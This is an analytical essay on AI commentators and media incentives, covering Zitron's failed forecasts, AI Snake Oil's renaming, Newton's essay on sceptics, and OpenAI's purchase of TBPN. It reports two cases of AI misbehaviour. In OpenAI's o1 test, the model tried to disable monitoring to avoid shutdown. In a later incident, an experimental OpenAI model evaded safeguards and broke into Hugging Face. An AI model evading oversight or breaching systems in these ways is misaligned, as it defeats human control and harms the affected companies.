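Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking it to favour right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He removed some predictions because he thought ChatGPT had misread the post, and others because nobody could test them or they were almost bound to come true. The result shows that Zitron made several bad forecasts with great confidence. The list was not a random sample, and a different one might contain more successes, so it does not show what share of all his forecasts failed.

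A Reddit user had listed among Zitron's failures a prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the original and found that Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised the money, so Luu didn't count the prediction as a failure. He didn't count it as a success either, because a company that spends more than it earns has few other options.

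Luu scored the forecasts alone, he clearly dislikes Zitron's writing, and he expects his own post to contain errors. He has already corrected one, after a reader pointed out that Zitron had probably been discussing OpenAI's GPT-4.5, not GPT-5. But he doesn't work at an AI lab or have an unusual financial stake in one, and in 2022 he published an equally harsh review of futurists who had promised too much progress, which makes it harder to dismiss him as a booster. Readers can also check the most important outcomes, such as Meta's revenue, without relying on his judgement.

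### Models that kept improving

Zitron's claims about what AI can do have held up less well than his claims about money. In the summer of 2024 he wrote that generative AI "cannot do much more than it is currently doing". On the forum Hacker News, the user simianwords collected similar passages from that year, including one in which Zitron saw no signs that the transformer, the design behind most chatbots, could do significantly more. These were forecasts, and other people also doubted that AI would progress.

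He later applied the same view to the past. In December 2024 he wrote that AI products had "effectively been trapped in amber for over a year". In January 2026 he said that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". Luu points out that the two statements, taken literally, imply no progress since late 2023. He concedes that Zitron was speaking loosely and that Zitron admitted some limited improvement in mid-2026. But the claim is false even when read loosely, because by early 2026 people were handing whole programming tasks to AI agents, which could write code, run it and fix their own mistakes. According to The Argument, the price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, had fallen to about a thousandth of GPT-4's price at release.

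In his August 2026 manifesto, Zitron responded to people who tell him to imagine what AI could do in a year. He wrote that he just had, and the answer was "the same thing, I guess?" That month OpenAI published Astra's ten results, and its 722 mathematical manuscripts followed in October. Luu's own example is more modest. With minutes of human effort, he had AI build a new text search engine and used it to speed up a popular search tool. He estimates that hiring people to do this would once have cost more than a million dollars.

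The manifesto suggests how someone could sincerely miss all this. Zitron rejects the charge that he never uses AI, and describes asking a chatbot to fix a problem with his son's Minecraft add-on. It took half an hour and "sort of" worked. He also finds chatbots good at explaining crash reports. A person who mostly tries AI on small household jobs may see little change from year to year, since the largest gains have come in long programming tasks and advanced mathematics. This could explain his impressions, but such experience is a weak basis for telling more than 100,000 people that the technology has stalled.

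### The defence, and the financial worries

Zitron (November 2026) complains in *Bursting Bubbles* that anyone who calls a bubble early hears that "being early is the same thing as being wrong". He thinks journalists hold sceptics to a higher standard than boosters, whose promises they repeat and then forget. He gives the example of Meta's metaverse, a virtual world that the company gave up on after spending $70 billion. He accepts that AI is now a dangerous tool for criminals, but writes that this does not disprove his larger thesis that AI's returns and abilities "have been and are overstated".

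The comparison with the metaverse is fair, and boosters have certainly made bad forecasts, but their errors don't make Zitron's any better. The thesis is also much weaker than what he wrote in 2024. Events could contradict his earlier claim that AI "cannot do much more", and they did. The newer claim, that AI's abilities are overstated, can be true of almost any technology that companies market. *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* (Heer, 2026) reports that when a Vanity Fair interviewer asked about his failed predictions, Zitron replied that he had learned a lot in two years.

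The financial part of his case has better support. The Argument cites a study by the research group Epoch AI, which found that OpenAI made money running GPT-5, but not enough to recover the cost of developing it before the next model replaced it. If each new model costs more than the last and is replaced as quickly, the company could keep losing money however popular its products are. This differs from Zitron's claim that serving customers is itself unprofitable, and it is more worrying because it doesn't depend on anyone lying about revenue.

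Other concerns could also hold even if AI is useful. A reader whom Tsai quotes expects customers to move to cheaper models that anyone can download, which would leave Anthropic and OpenAI unable to pay for the computing power they have ordered. The reader also worries that insurers and private lenders have put money into data centres that may exceed demand. In August 2026 Zitron wrote that Microsoft's disclosures suggested OpenAI accounted for around 70% of the company's AI revenue in its 2026 financial year. If so, Microsoft's AI business depends heavily on one customer that was still raising money from investors. Work like this is presumably why the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, introduced its podcast episode *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025) by calling his research on AI finances essential reading "even for his critics".

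His estimates of the industry's size look much too low. He told Vanity Fair that, without "all of the insane financialization", large language models were probably a $30 billion-a-year industry. In September 2026, *'Making Lemonade out of Lemons' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) put that year's revenue at $100–120 billion for Anthropic and more than $80 billion for OpenAI. Both sets of figures can be right only if more than four fifths of that revenue would disappear once investors stopped subsidising the customers. Some of it might, since many start-ups pay for AI with venture capital. But large established companies also buy these services, and it is hard to see why nearly all of them would stop.

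### Capture, selection or conviction

Michał Zalewski, a security researcher and writer whom Luu quotes, thinks Zitron's popularity shows how audiences reward extreme positions. He argues that provocative opinions bring attention, which encourages writers to "self-radicalize" until the opinion becomes "a personal brand". Zitron's shift from arguing that the economics are poor to alleging widespread fraud fits this pattern. But it also fits a writer who is sure of the conclusion and looks for new arguments when the old ones fail, which people do even without an audience.

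In March 2024 Zitron was asking whether AI had peaked, and in November 2026 he was still predicting a collapse. During that time the newsletter grew into a business. This pattern is consistent with reader selection. Moderators may have sorted the readers further. Luu relays complaints from Reddit users that people who post evidence of AI progress on Zitron's forum get banned, although Luu did not test this.

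Selection does not rule out a milder kind of capture, in which readers make it harder for him to change his mind. In 2024 he had another job to fall back on, but by August 2026 the newsletter and podcast were his living, and his most popular brand was the "Hater's Guide". If he decided that AI companies had sound businesses, he would have to tell people who had paid him to explain the opposite. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has ever influenced his writing. Useful evidence would be how many subscribers cancelled after posts in which he conceded a point, and whether he conceded less afterwards.

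*The AI Hater's Manifesto* concedes that AI is "an interesting technology" that can speed up small pieces of work, which its readers are unlikely to welcome. Zitron's admission about cybercrime is a larger concession, although he turns it into a criticism of the companies. A writer completely captured by his audience would have little reason to include either. On the public record, conviction and reader selection explain his position well enough without capture, though capture remains possible. The case for it would be much stronger if he had once been enthusiastic about AI, or if someone found him privately admitting what he denies in print.

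The market doesn't force writers on AI to be extreme, either. Luu guesses that Willison, who mostly writes careful accounts of what new models can and can't do, has a larger audience than Zitron among programmers. Willison appears to support himself through sponsors instead of subscribers. His readers use AI at work and can test his claims the same day, which gives him a reason to be accurate that Zitron mostly lacks.

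### Why the readers stayed

Zitron's mailing list grew by more than 40% between the two published figures, even as his forecasts failed. Many of his readers don't seem to read him mainly for the forecasts. In the discussion under simianwords' collection, one person wrote that nobody can time the end of a bubble, so the predictions "aren't relevant", while Zitron's data and analysis are. Another reinterpreted his statement that waiting a year would not fix AI video, saying that "fixed" meant becoming a business that justifies the expense. A third argued that AI had improved only in a straight line, so Zitron had been right all along.

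Zitron makes two separate arguments, so evidence that models have improved doesn't refute his financial one, and a bubble that has not burst may still burst next year. His forecasts have also become harder to check. He wrote at one point that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", though he stood by his existing prediction, and Luu found that most of his later forecasts were either untestable or not yet due. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, distortion increases when feedback is unlikely, and an undated forecast of collapse makes feedback less likely. Luu wonders whether the earlier failed forecasts prompted the change. Zitron's explanation was that it is more useful to describe what the end of the bubble would look like, which is reasonable if the description is precise enough to test.

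Most subscribers also lose nothing when he is wrong. For $7 a month, someone who dislikes AI at work can read a writer who shares that dislike and swears about it, whatever happens to Meta's revenue. Some readers probably do have something to lose. Zitron invites tips through the messaging service on Bloomberg's financial terminals, so he evidently expects people in finance to read him, and anyone who had bet against AI shares expecting a mid-2026 crash could have lost money. Those readers would be the most likely to cancel.

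Disappointed readers may already have left. The subscriber count can still rise as long as more people join than leave, and polls suggest AI is unpopular enough to supply many potential subscribers. Someone who signed up in August 2026 would not have been waiting for the bubble to burst by June, and may never have heard the prediction that it would.

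## Writers who risked their readers' disagreement: AI Snake Oil and Platformer

If audiences strongly influence the writers who depend on them, a writer who publishes something unwelcome should lose readers, and few writers should try it. Two newsletters offer a partial test. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, renamed their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, to present AI as a technology comparable to electricity. Casey Newton of Platformer told AI sceptics that their comforting view was mistaken. Both newsletters kept a large readership, but their writers had changed their views less than the headlines suggest.

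### From AI Snake Oil to normal technology

The newsletter's old name, AI Snake Oil, came from Kapoor's doctoral work on how badly AI predicts social events, according to the Carnegie Endowment's notes to an interview with him. In that work, he and Narayanan found major flaws in research on predicting civil wars. The newsletter later criticised products such as a tool that Toronto used to predict when a public beach would be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the AI Snake Oil project as "calling out dubious and harmful AI applications deployed here and now".

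In April 2025, still under the old name, they published a long essay, "AI as Normal Technology". It argues that AI's benefits and dangers arise when people put it to use, not when a lab develops it. A lab improves a model, then companies build products on it, users learn to work with those products, and organisations and laws adapt. A better model does little to speed up the later steps, so AI could advance quickly while society changed slowly. They did not mean that the change would be small, and wrote, "To view AI as normal is not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

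The essay became the most influential thing either of them had written, and that September they renamed the newsletter AI as Normal Technology after it. In the announcement, they wrote that the response was "a strong signal to spend more of our time" on AI's medium-term future. They were also expanding the essay into a book, due in 2027, which gave them a commercial reason for the new name. The renaming followed readers' enthusiasm, so it is poor evidence that writers can defy an audience. If anything, it shows an audience changing what two writers worked on.

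The change was mostly in subject matter. Narayanan and Kapoor did not disown the old name, and they still list selected essays from that period. Of the eight essays they now call foundational, three date from 2024, before they published the thesis. In one of these, they argued that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI were too unreliable to guide policy. They also continued to doubt the industry's larger promises, and in June 2026 they published "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't".

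Narayanan and Kapoor did correct one opinion. They had attributed the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast to a cognitive bias, but in the renaming post they wrote, "We now realize that we were wrong." Early internet users had years to get used to the technology before they could afford it at home, while new AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor still thought that actual use was spreading slowly. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

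The same post did contradict some readers. Interest in the essay had surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, apparently because people disappointed by the model took it as proof that AI was "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they might not have understood the thesis, which doesn't depend on progress stalling. They also wrote, "Don't let the title fool you into thinking we are AI skeptics".

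Few readers seem to have minded. Two commenters praised the post, one calling it "a breath of fresh air". On the AI as Normal Technology website, the post has 189 likes and the original essay has 565, but likes don't measure disapproval. The newsletter's own description gives over 60,000 readers, while Sidestack's newsletter directory entry, *AI as Normal Technology*, lists more than 78,000 free subscribers under the new name. Neither figure is dated. They show no sign of a mass departure, though new readers could have replaced sceptics who left.

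The thesis also pleased a new audience. People in charge of AI strategy at various companies told Narayanan and Kapoor that they had been thinking along similar lines but had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype. The essay "backed up their intuitions", which is close to what Mullainathan and Shleifer assumed readers enjoy.

Narayanan and Kapoor did expose themselves to feedback by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself, which in 2025 they thought was nowhere close. DeepMind's chief has since said that AI's help in building its successors is a major factor in his lab's progress. This makes their concession more important, although it is not the runaway process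 they had in mind.

### Newton against the sceptics

*The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, which Casey Newton published in Platformer in December 2024, divided AI's critics into two camps. The first held that AI "is fake and sucks", a view Newton associated with people outside the industry. He sided with the second camp, which he associated with people who build or study AI, and which held that it is "real and dangerous".

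He argued that AI was real, citing ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the $250 billion that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure the next year, and uses that included detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. He then argued that sceptics kept "staring at the floor", focusing on what AI still did badly while engineers extended what it could do. Marcus had mocked GPT-2's arithmetic and GPT-3's reasoning, but by 2023 GPT-4 answered his test questions correctly.

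Newton's evidence of danger was thinner. Amazon's chief security officer had reported that attempted attacks on the company rose from about 100 million to 750 million a day within six or seven months, but the passage Newton quoted did not give AI's share of the increase. In the other example, OpenAI tested its o1 model by leading it to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal. The model tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. Newton added that this was probably no reason to panic, because OpenAI had given the model free rein to be devious.

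He had emailed Marcus before publishing, and he printed some of the answers. Marcus thought companies trained new models on the examples he had published, so the models passed those but failed slight variations. He also doubted that past growth would continue: "Babies double in size every month or two until they don't."

Marcus answered the essay in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He agreed with Newton that governments should prepare for dangerous AI immediately, even if there was only a 5% chance that Marcus was wrong about progress slowing. But he objected that Newton had linked him to the view that superintelligence might never arrive, even though he had told Newton by email that human-level AI would come and would need new ideas. He also rejected the choice between fake AI and dangerous AI, because an unreliable system can still produce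 propaganda or pick the wrong military target. He suspected that several successes on Newton's list came from specialised systems, although Newton had said he meant generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

David Karpf, a George Washington University professor who calls himself both an AI sceptic and a fan of Newton, made the objection about danger more precise in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. He argued that a technology can do harm because it works and spreads further than anyone planned, or because institutions come to rely on it before it works. His example of the second was ShotSpotter, a system for locating gunfire that police departments bought. An audit later found that it was wasting New York officers' time. Newton's division leaves no place for someone who thinks AI is dangerous because it doesn't work. Another critic, Benjamin Riley, counted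 at least nine kinds of sceptic, and Willison (2024) accepted Riley's description of him as a technical sceptic.

Events have since supported Newton's view of how the models would progress, but also his critics' objection to how he divided people into camps. Marcus's second reply, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, pointed to 18 months of results that looked "more incremental than exponential". Within two years he was applauding a model's solutions to long-standing mathematical problems. He can answer that he had expected any further progress to need more than extra data and computing power, but that claim is hard to disprove because labs are always changing their methods. The objection that Newton misdescribed the sceptics doesn't depend on how well later models performed.

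### Who objected and who paid

Newton went against a popular opinion. The newsletter writer Max Read described strong anti-AI sentiment on social media at the time and took the essay as an early sign of a reaction against it. Zitron called the essay's rhetoric "disgraceful" on Bluesky. In Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, Paris Marx described the essay as a broadside by an "establishment tech journalist". Birchtree's blog post *AI, self-driving, and evolving your opinions on new tech over time* was more sympathetic and expressed regret that online arguments push people into extreme positions.

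Angry people on Bluesky are not necessarily Platformer subscribers, however. Platformer has long written for technology executives, policy professionals and communications staff, many of whom presumably work for the companies that sceptics attack. Being told that AI is real would not offend them. Newton probably risked his standing among other writers more than his income. After the criticism, he defended the essay in a follow-up for Platformer's paying subscribers, on whom his income depended.

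He did not publish how many of them cancelled. Platformer (2024) reported 190,196 subscribers that September, about 35,000 more than a year earlier, along with an 11% rise in revenue and a drop in the churn rate from 4.19% to 2.7%. In September 2025, nine months after the essay, Platformer reported 200,000 free subscribers and "thousands" of paying ones, but did not give a new churn rate. Annual growth in the total had therefore fallen from about 23% to 5%.

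A backlash could cause a slowdown like this, but so could many other things. Newton mostly blamed himself for getting fewer scoops, and said revenue follows scoops fairly closely. He also blamed leaving Substack, which used to send him new subscribers, and X, which had been the best place to promote his work. The same twelve months included the essay, a change of president that made Platformer's usual subject seem less relevant, and news of a conflict of interest that might have put some readers off.

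### A partner at Anthropic

In January 2025, the month after the essay, Newton's boyfriend started work as a software engineer at Anthropic. They became engaged in February 2026. According to Platformer's *Ethics policy*, Newton's partner found the job independently, and Anthropic did not know about the relationship when he applied. The couple share household expenses but otherwise keep their finances separate. Under the policy, his partner won't pass on confidential information or act as a source. Newton emails the disclosure to new subscribers and links to it at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry.

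Newton's partner had not started the job when the essay appeared, so the job is a weak explanation for it, although the application may have overlapped with the essay. The policy does not date the application, and nothing in the public record connects the two. The job matters more for what Newton has written since. Anthropic now pays part of the couple's household income, which would make it more awkward for him to conclude that the company was a fraud or a menace. His general position is much the same as it was before his partner joined Anthropic. In September 2026, *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) urged readers to take labs' warnings seriously while calling the companies "flawed messengers" who could be accused of marketing.

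Newton's sources could have influenced him earlier. The essay grew out of a conference in Berkeley, where he met people who build and study AI. He wrote that nobody there seemed to want faster development. Zitron had accused him of repeating Mark Zuckerberg's claims about the metaverse to keep his access to Meta, and Karpf thought he sympathized with "the optimists and the builders". But engineers know things that outsiders don't, so spending time with them can also persuade someone honestly.

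### What protected them

The simplest explanation is that these writers could publish what they did because they were not reversing their earlier positions. Narayanan and Kapoor had never said that all AI was snake oil, and Newton had taken chatbots seriously since soon after ChatGPT appeared. Zitron, by contrast, would be reversing himself if he announced that AI companies have sound businesses.

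Income from other sources must have helped. Narayanan and Kapoor have had careers at Princeton that did not depend on subscribers. Newton had Hard Fork, a podcast that he and Kevin Roose made for the New York Times until September 2026, when they announced a successor with the public broadcaster NPR. But the podcast had its own audience, which also rewarded him for treating AI as important. In *What was Hard Fork?*, Newton (2026) wrote, "The more we talked about AI, the more people listened". Platformer also sells advertising, but not to companies it covers.

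A reputation among experts protects academics in particular from pressure to please their readers, because experts notice errors and can't be won over with flattery. Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend reading to one another, praised Narayanan and Kapoor's work, and the two have repeatedly debated people who expect superintelligence soon. Experts can have fashions and factions too, so academics still have an audience to please, though it is probably harder to fool.

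Paying readers may also tolerate disagreement if they subscribe for something other than opinion. Platformer's readers pay largely for scoops, and executives who need its reporting have reason to stay after a column they dislike. *A Year of Platformer on Substack* (Tsai, 2021) quotes Newton, who once wrote that he could lose his job only if thousands of people independently decided to "fire" him. This protects a writer well when readers disagree with one another, but much less when they share a belief, because one article can then offend them all.

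Newton's readers have influenced him on other matters. After far-right extremism came to light on Substack in late 2023, they pressed him to investigate and then overwhelmingly encouraged him to leave, which he did. Hundreds bought annual subscriptions when he announced the move. He spoke to several prominent writers whose readers were asking them to leave, and almost none of them left. He wrote that they had bet the controversy would pass, and added, "And it worked!" If he is right, readers complain far more often than they cancel, and some writers may fear their audiences more than they need to.

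### Measuring the pressure

These two examples cannot show how common audience capture is, because the most captured writers would never publish their disagreement. Suppose 100 newsletter writers come to doubt something their readers believe. Eighty keep quiet, 20 publish, and 15 of those 20 lose almost no readers. Someone who read only the published articles would conclude that dissent is usually safe, although fear of readers might have silenced most of the 100. The five who did lose readers could also be hard to find if some had closed their newsletters.

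As with Zitron, subscriber losses after each post would be much better evidence. If Platformer had 5,000 paying subscribers and lost 2.7% of them a month, about 135 would leave in an ordinary month, and chance alone would rarely move that number by more than about 25. An essay that drove away another 50 would stand out in Newton's own records but not in a yearly total of 200,000 mostly free readers. The count would have to include people who switch off automatic renewal, since an annual subscriber who cancels over an essay can remain on the list for months.

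Companies that host newsletters could compare these losses across thousands of writers. Better still, they could help a writer send an unwelcome post to a random half of subscribers a week before the rest. Any difference in cancellations that week would almost certainly come from the post. The companies could then check whether writers who lost more subscribers avoided the subject afterwards. These data would still omit posts that writers decided not to send, so researchers would have to ask writers in confidence what they had held back.

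## Shows made for the industry: TBPN, its sale to OpenAI, and All-In

Newsletters such as Zitron's earn a little from each of many subscribers. A talk show made for one industry can earn far more per viewer from a few companies that want to reach its audience. TBPN, a daily show about technology and business, did this so well that OpenAI bought it in April 2026. The show kept its hosts and format after the sale, which makes it easier to examine how much of its slant came from ownership.

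### Seventy thousand valuable viewers

John Coogan and Jordi Hays, both former start-up founders, launched a podcast called Technology Brothers in October 2024. In March 2025 they renamed it the Technology Business Programming Network, or TBPN, and began streaming it live for three hours every weekday. The NPR report *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes the show's friendly interviews, industry gossip and giant gong, which the hosts bang to celebrate funding rounds.

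TBPN has a small audience, around 70,000 viewers per episode according to The Next Web's *OpenAI buys TBPN, Silicon Valley's favourite tech talk show* (2026). Citing the Wall Street Journal, the article reported advertising revenue of about $5 million in 2025 and more than $30 million expected in 2026, with a staff of 11. The table divides advertising income by audience for TBPN and the New York Times.

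| Outlet and year | Advertising income | Audience | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBPN, 2025 | $5 million | 70,000 viewers per episode | $71 |
| TBPN, 2026 (expected) | $30 million | 70,000 viewers per episode | $429 |
| TBPN, 2026 (expected) | $30 million | 419,000 followers on X and YouTube | $72 |
| New York Times, 2024 | $506 million | 11.4 million subscribers | $44 |

More than 70,000 people must watch TBPN over a year, so the third row instead counts everyone who follows it on X or YouTube. TBPN's figure is still higher than the Times's, which would be much lower if it included people who see its adverts without subscribing. The Times also collects about $156 a year from each subscriber. The $30 million is less certain than the other figures. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* gave a target of only $15 million for 2026, which would make the third row's figure lower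 than the Times's. But when an interviewer suggested $30 million to Coogan in July, he replied, "Something around there."

That interview, Newcomer's *John Coogan on Selling TBPN to OpenAI* (2026), explains how the business worked. Advertisers usually pay a set price per thousand views. Coogan joked that on those terms another 10,000 views might earn a show $50, or $5 per thousand. At 250 episodes a year, TBPN's expected income from all its sponsors combined was about $1,700 per thousand views. Sponsors signed annual contracts, appeared in every episode, and got marketing advice from the hosts.

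Such prices can make sense for companies that sell to other companies. Suppose a sponsor pays $1 million a year and earns $20,000 from each new business customer. It would need 50 customers to break even, or one in every 1,400 of the show's 70,000 viewers. A sponsor that earns $20 from each customer would need 50,000 of those viewers to buy.

This arrangement removes much of the usual pressure to attract clicks. Coogan said the hosts had no "absolute mandate" to increase views. But they need to keep as viewers the founders, investors and executives whom sponsors want to reach, who are also the show's guests. Before the sale, TBPN's sponsors included Ramp, which sells corporate cards, and Google's Gemini division. Its guests included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Coogan once read Zuckerberg an advert for Ramp before interviewing him. According to Above Avalon's *Acquiring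 TBPN Is an OpenAI Hail Mary Pass*, publicists across Silicon Valley decided early on that the show was a safe place for their clients.

Coogan calls the show's friendly manner "golden retriever mode" and says that he and Hays go easy on young companies because they know how hard it is to start one. When a founder's pitch makes little sense, they might ask for a round of applause for corporate jargon. The show does cover scandals. After the payroll company Rippling accused its rival Deel of spying, the hosts wore James Bond-style tuxedos for about a week. They also discussed whether customers would care, and Coogan doubted that many would.

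### The sale to OpenAI

OpenAI announced the purchase on 2 April 2026. Fidji Simo, who ran its consumer and business products, gave the company's reasons in a message to staff, *OpenAI acquires TBPN* (Simo, 2026). She wrote that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us" because the company was driving such a large technological change. She said OpenAI had a responsibility to help create a "constructive conversation" about AI, centred on the people who build and use it. In her view, TBPN already hosted that conversation, so buying it made more sense than starting a rival. She also wanted the hosts to work on OpenAI's marketing when they were off the air.

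The agreement lets TBPN choose its own programmes and guests and make its own editorial decisions, under a provision that Tubefilter's *TBPN makes millions by covering Silicon Valley like ‘SportsCenter’* (2026) calls the "Editorial Independence Covenant". But the show reports to Chris Lehane, a former senior strategist in the Clinton administration who is now OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. He is also responsible for improving OpenAI's standing with governments and the public.

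Neither side disclosed the price. Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) relayed a figure in the "low hundreds of millions", and Coogan has declined to confirm one. The technology writer Om Malik, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Om Malik and Ben Thompson on OpenAI Buying TBPN* (2026), put it at $150 million, or about $2,100 for each viewer of an average episode. Futrelle, in *The AI Sector's Crass Bid for Media Domination*, notes that Jeff Bezos paid $250 million in 2013 for the Washington Post, which then had a weekday circulation of around 450,000, or about $560 per copy before adjusting for inflation. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion, so it could easily afford the higher rate.

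Lehane argued that OpenAI had a selfish reason to respect the show's independence. He told Semafor that TBPN would be more effective the more independent it was and the more people recognised this. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology at the University of Washington, warned in comments to NPR that viewers may take the show less seriously if it looks like a company organ. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "I don't expect them to go any easier on us". Coogan told viewers that because the show was live, the hosts did not need anyone's approval for what they said.

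Live broadcasting makes it hard for OpenAI to censor a remark in advance, but the hosts can avoid an awkward subject without breaking any promise of editorial independence, and viewers may never notice. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, an outlet would gain from a credible promise of honesty but cannot make one. A contract that stops OpenAI from interfering solves only part of this problem, because the hosts can still choose to protect their employer.

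Many critics thought there was little independence to protect. Patrick Redford of the website Defector, whom Futrelle quotes, found the show so devoted to powerful people in technology that it was already "indistinguishable from marketing". PPC Land's *OpenAI buys TBPN, the tech show that never asked hard questions* concluded that nobody had really tested the hosts' independence, because their views already matched the industry's interests. Newcomer asked Coogan why OpenAI would pay people who already praised it, since praise is worth more from someone a company does not pay. Coogan called this a good point but replied that the value he and Hays added should outweigh the loss of credibility.

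Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, saw the purchase as one more sign that OpenAI lacked a plan. *OpenAI's TBPN deal shows how talent, media, and influence are collapsing* (Hunt, 2026) was more favourable. Jonathan Hunt runs media for the software company HubSpot, which has bought several publications of its own, so he has an interest in defending such deals. He argued that viewers care about the people they trust and not about "who signs the checks". This may be true while the people stay the same, although local stations lost some viewers after Sinclair bought them. Hunt conceded that such a small audience would be hard to make money from without branded content and advertising, which would make editorial independence difficult to sustain.

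Hays had once been wary of outside money. When The Information asked in 2025 whether the hosts planned to find investors, he said they could probably raise $15 million within an hour, but added, "I believe that it would destroy us."

### TBPN under its new owner

Soon after the sale, a court heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its move away from non-profit status. TBPN invited Mike Isaac, a New York Times reporter, to describe the trial. Coogan told Newcomer that the show often brings in an outsider to discuss OpenAI because viewers know that person is independent. This is a sensible precaution. TBPN's short summary of the conversation with Isaac covers Musk's legal strategy and the scene in the courtroom but not OpenAI's defence, though a few lines of publicity are weak evidence of how balanced it was.

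TBPN faced a harder test in July, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its experimental models had evaded safeguards and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Politicians from both parties called for investigations. On TBPN, Hays remarked that wherever people are afraid, companies have a chance to sell them a solution. Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* cites the remark as an example of insiders presenting the attack as good for business. The remark is one sentence from a show that broadcasts about 15 hours a week, so Hays may well have criticised OpenAI at other times.

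The remark suited OpenAI, but it also suited TBPN's audience. A founder who hears about a new kind of cyberattack may wonder who will sell the defence, and Hays could have said the same thing a year earlier. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who does not work for an AI lab, also passed over the public alarm. According to Columbia Journalism Review, he focused on how the AI agents had communicated with one another and compared their organisation to Philip II of Macedon's army. Two shows with different owners treated the incident mainly as something interesting to people in technology, which suggests that ownership was not the main reason they did so.

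The hosts were also friendly toward OpenAI before the sale. Altman invested in Coogan's first company, the meal-replacement maker Soylent, in 2013. Coogan told Newcomer that when OpenAI decided to put adverts in ChatGPT, he and Hays were almost alone in celebrating. They like advertising as a business, so they asked OpenAI's staff how large it could grow and what the trade-offs were, while other interviewers asked whether it was a bad idea. Coogan thought this led to a better conversation, but it also made viewers less likely to hear the case against the adverts, even though no owner had asked for that.

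Audience demand, access to guests and the hosts' own convictions all favoured the same tone, so their effects are hard to separate. Coogan had founded companies and worked at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm, before he had an audience. Viewers who shared his enthusiasm then began watching the show. This looks more like reader selection than audience capture, and the founders and executives who agreed to appear had a similar reason to choose the show.

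Ownership better explains what changed around the show. TBPN dropped all its advertising when the deal closed, but by July about ten sponsors had returned, including Ramp. It now also runs adverts for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. After each broadcast the hosts are available to help OpenAI with marketing, much of it aimed at large companies. Coogan expects this work to provide "complete justification for the deal". He says the show's guests include the chief executives of many such companies, so the hosts now interview people their employer hopes to sell to.

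Viewers get only a modest reminder that OpenAI owns TBPN. OpenAI's logo appears on the ticker, and Coogan said the hosts had mentioned the ownership on air until people told them they already knew. His interviewer thought Newton went too far in disclosing his partner's job at Anthropic, but still wondered whether TBPN made its ownership clear enough. Regular viewers almost certainly knew about the sale, but the reminder matters more for people who discover the show later or see only a short clip on social media. Such clips bring TBPN most of its attention, according to Above Avalon.

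Because TBPN publishes its episodes, researchers could measure the new owner's influence by counting how often the hosts challenged a decision by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google before and after April 2026. Suppose the hosts had challenged each company in 20% of the segments about it. If the figure then fell to 10% for OpenAI and stayed at 20% for the other two, the new owner would be the likely cause. If it stayed the same for all three, the hosts' audience and convictions would explain the coverage better. The researchers would also need to count which stories the hosts ignored and which guests stopped coming. Axios wondered at the time of the sale whether executives from OpenAI's competitors would still appear. Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, appeared in July, but AMD supplies OpenAI rather than competing with it.

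### Hosts with money in AI

The hosts of All-In, all four of them investors, have a more direct interest in the industry than TBPN's hosts did before the sale. Jason Calacanis made about $100 million from an early stake in Uber, and Chamath Palihapitiya's firm was an early backer of Groq, which designs AI chips. David Sacks, a former PayPal executive, is a close ally of President Trump. Columbia Journalism Review describes the show as "accelerationist", meaning that it favours rapid AI development without regulation. In September, All-In asked whether an Anthropic researcher's public resignation was a "psyop".

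Coogan used to joke that All-In's real problem was its lack of adverts. Without adverts, the show depends less on its audience for income, so audience demand is a weaker explanation for its slant. A host with $100 million in AI companies would gain $1 million if a friendlier political climate raised their value by 1%, which could easily matter more than losing some listeners. But people usually invest in a technology because they think it will succeed, so the investments are also evidence that the hosts mean what they say. Eric Newcomer, who interviewed Coogan, complained that All-In seems authentic because the hosts argue with real emotion, while they keep quiet about their strategic and financial conflicts.

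The a16z Show comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has committed billions of dollars to AI start-ups. The firm courted reporters in its early years but soured on them after they began asking critical questions about the firm and Zenefits, one of its companies. It built its own media operation instead. In 2021 it launched Future, a website that promised optimistic writing about technology. According to Futrelle, the site closed in less than a year and a half, and the Bloomberg journalist Brad Stone called it a "snooze fest".

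Future failed to attract enough readers in technology, even though its owner had plenty of money and wanted optimistic coverage. TBPN offered the same outlook along with daily news, jokes and two hosts people enjoyed watching. Agreeing with an audience's beliefs may therefore help a show only when it has something else to offer. Similarly, in the Boston Herald experiments, people tolerated slant toward their own side without clearly seeking it out.

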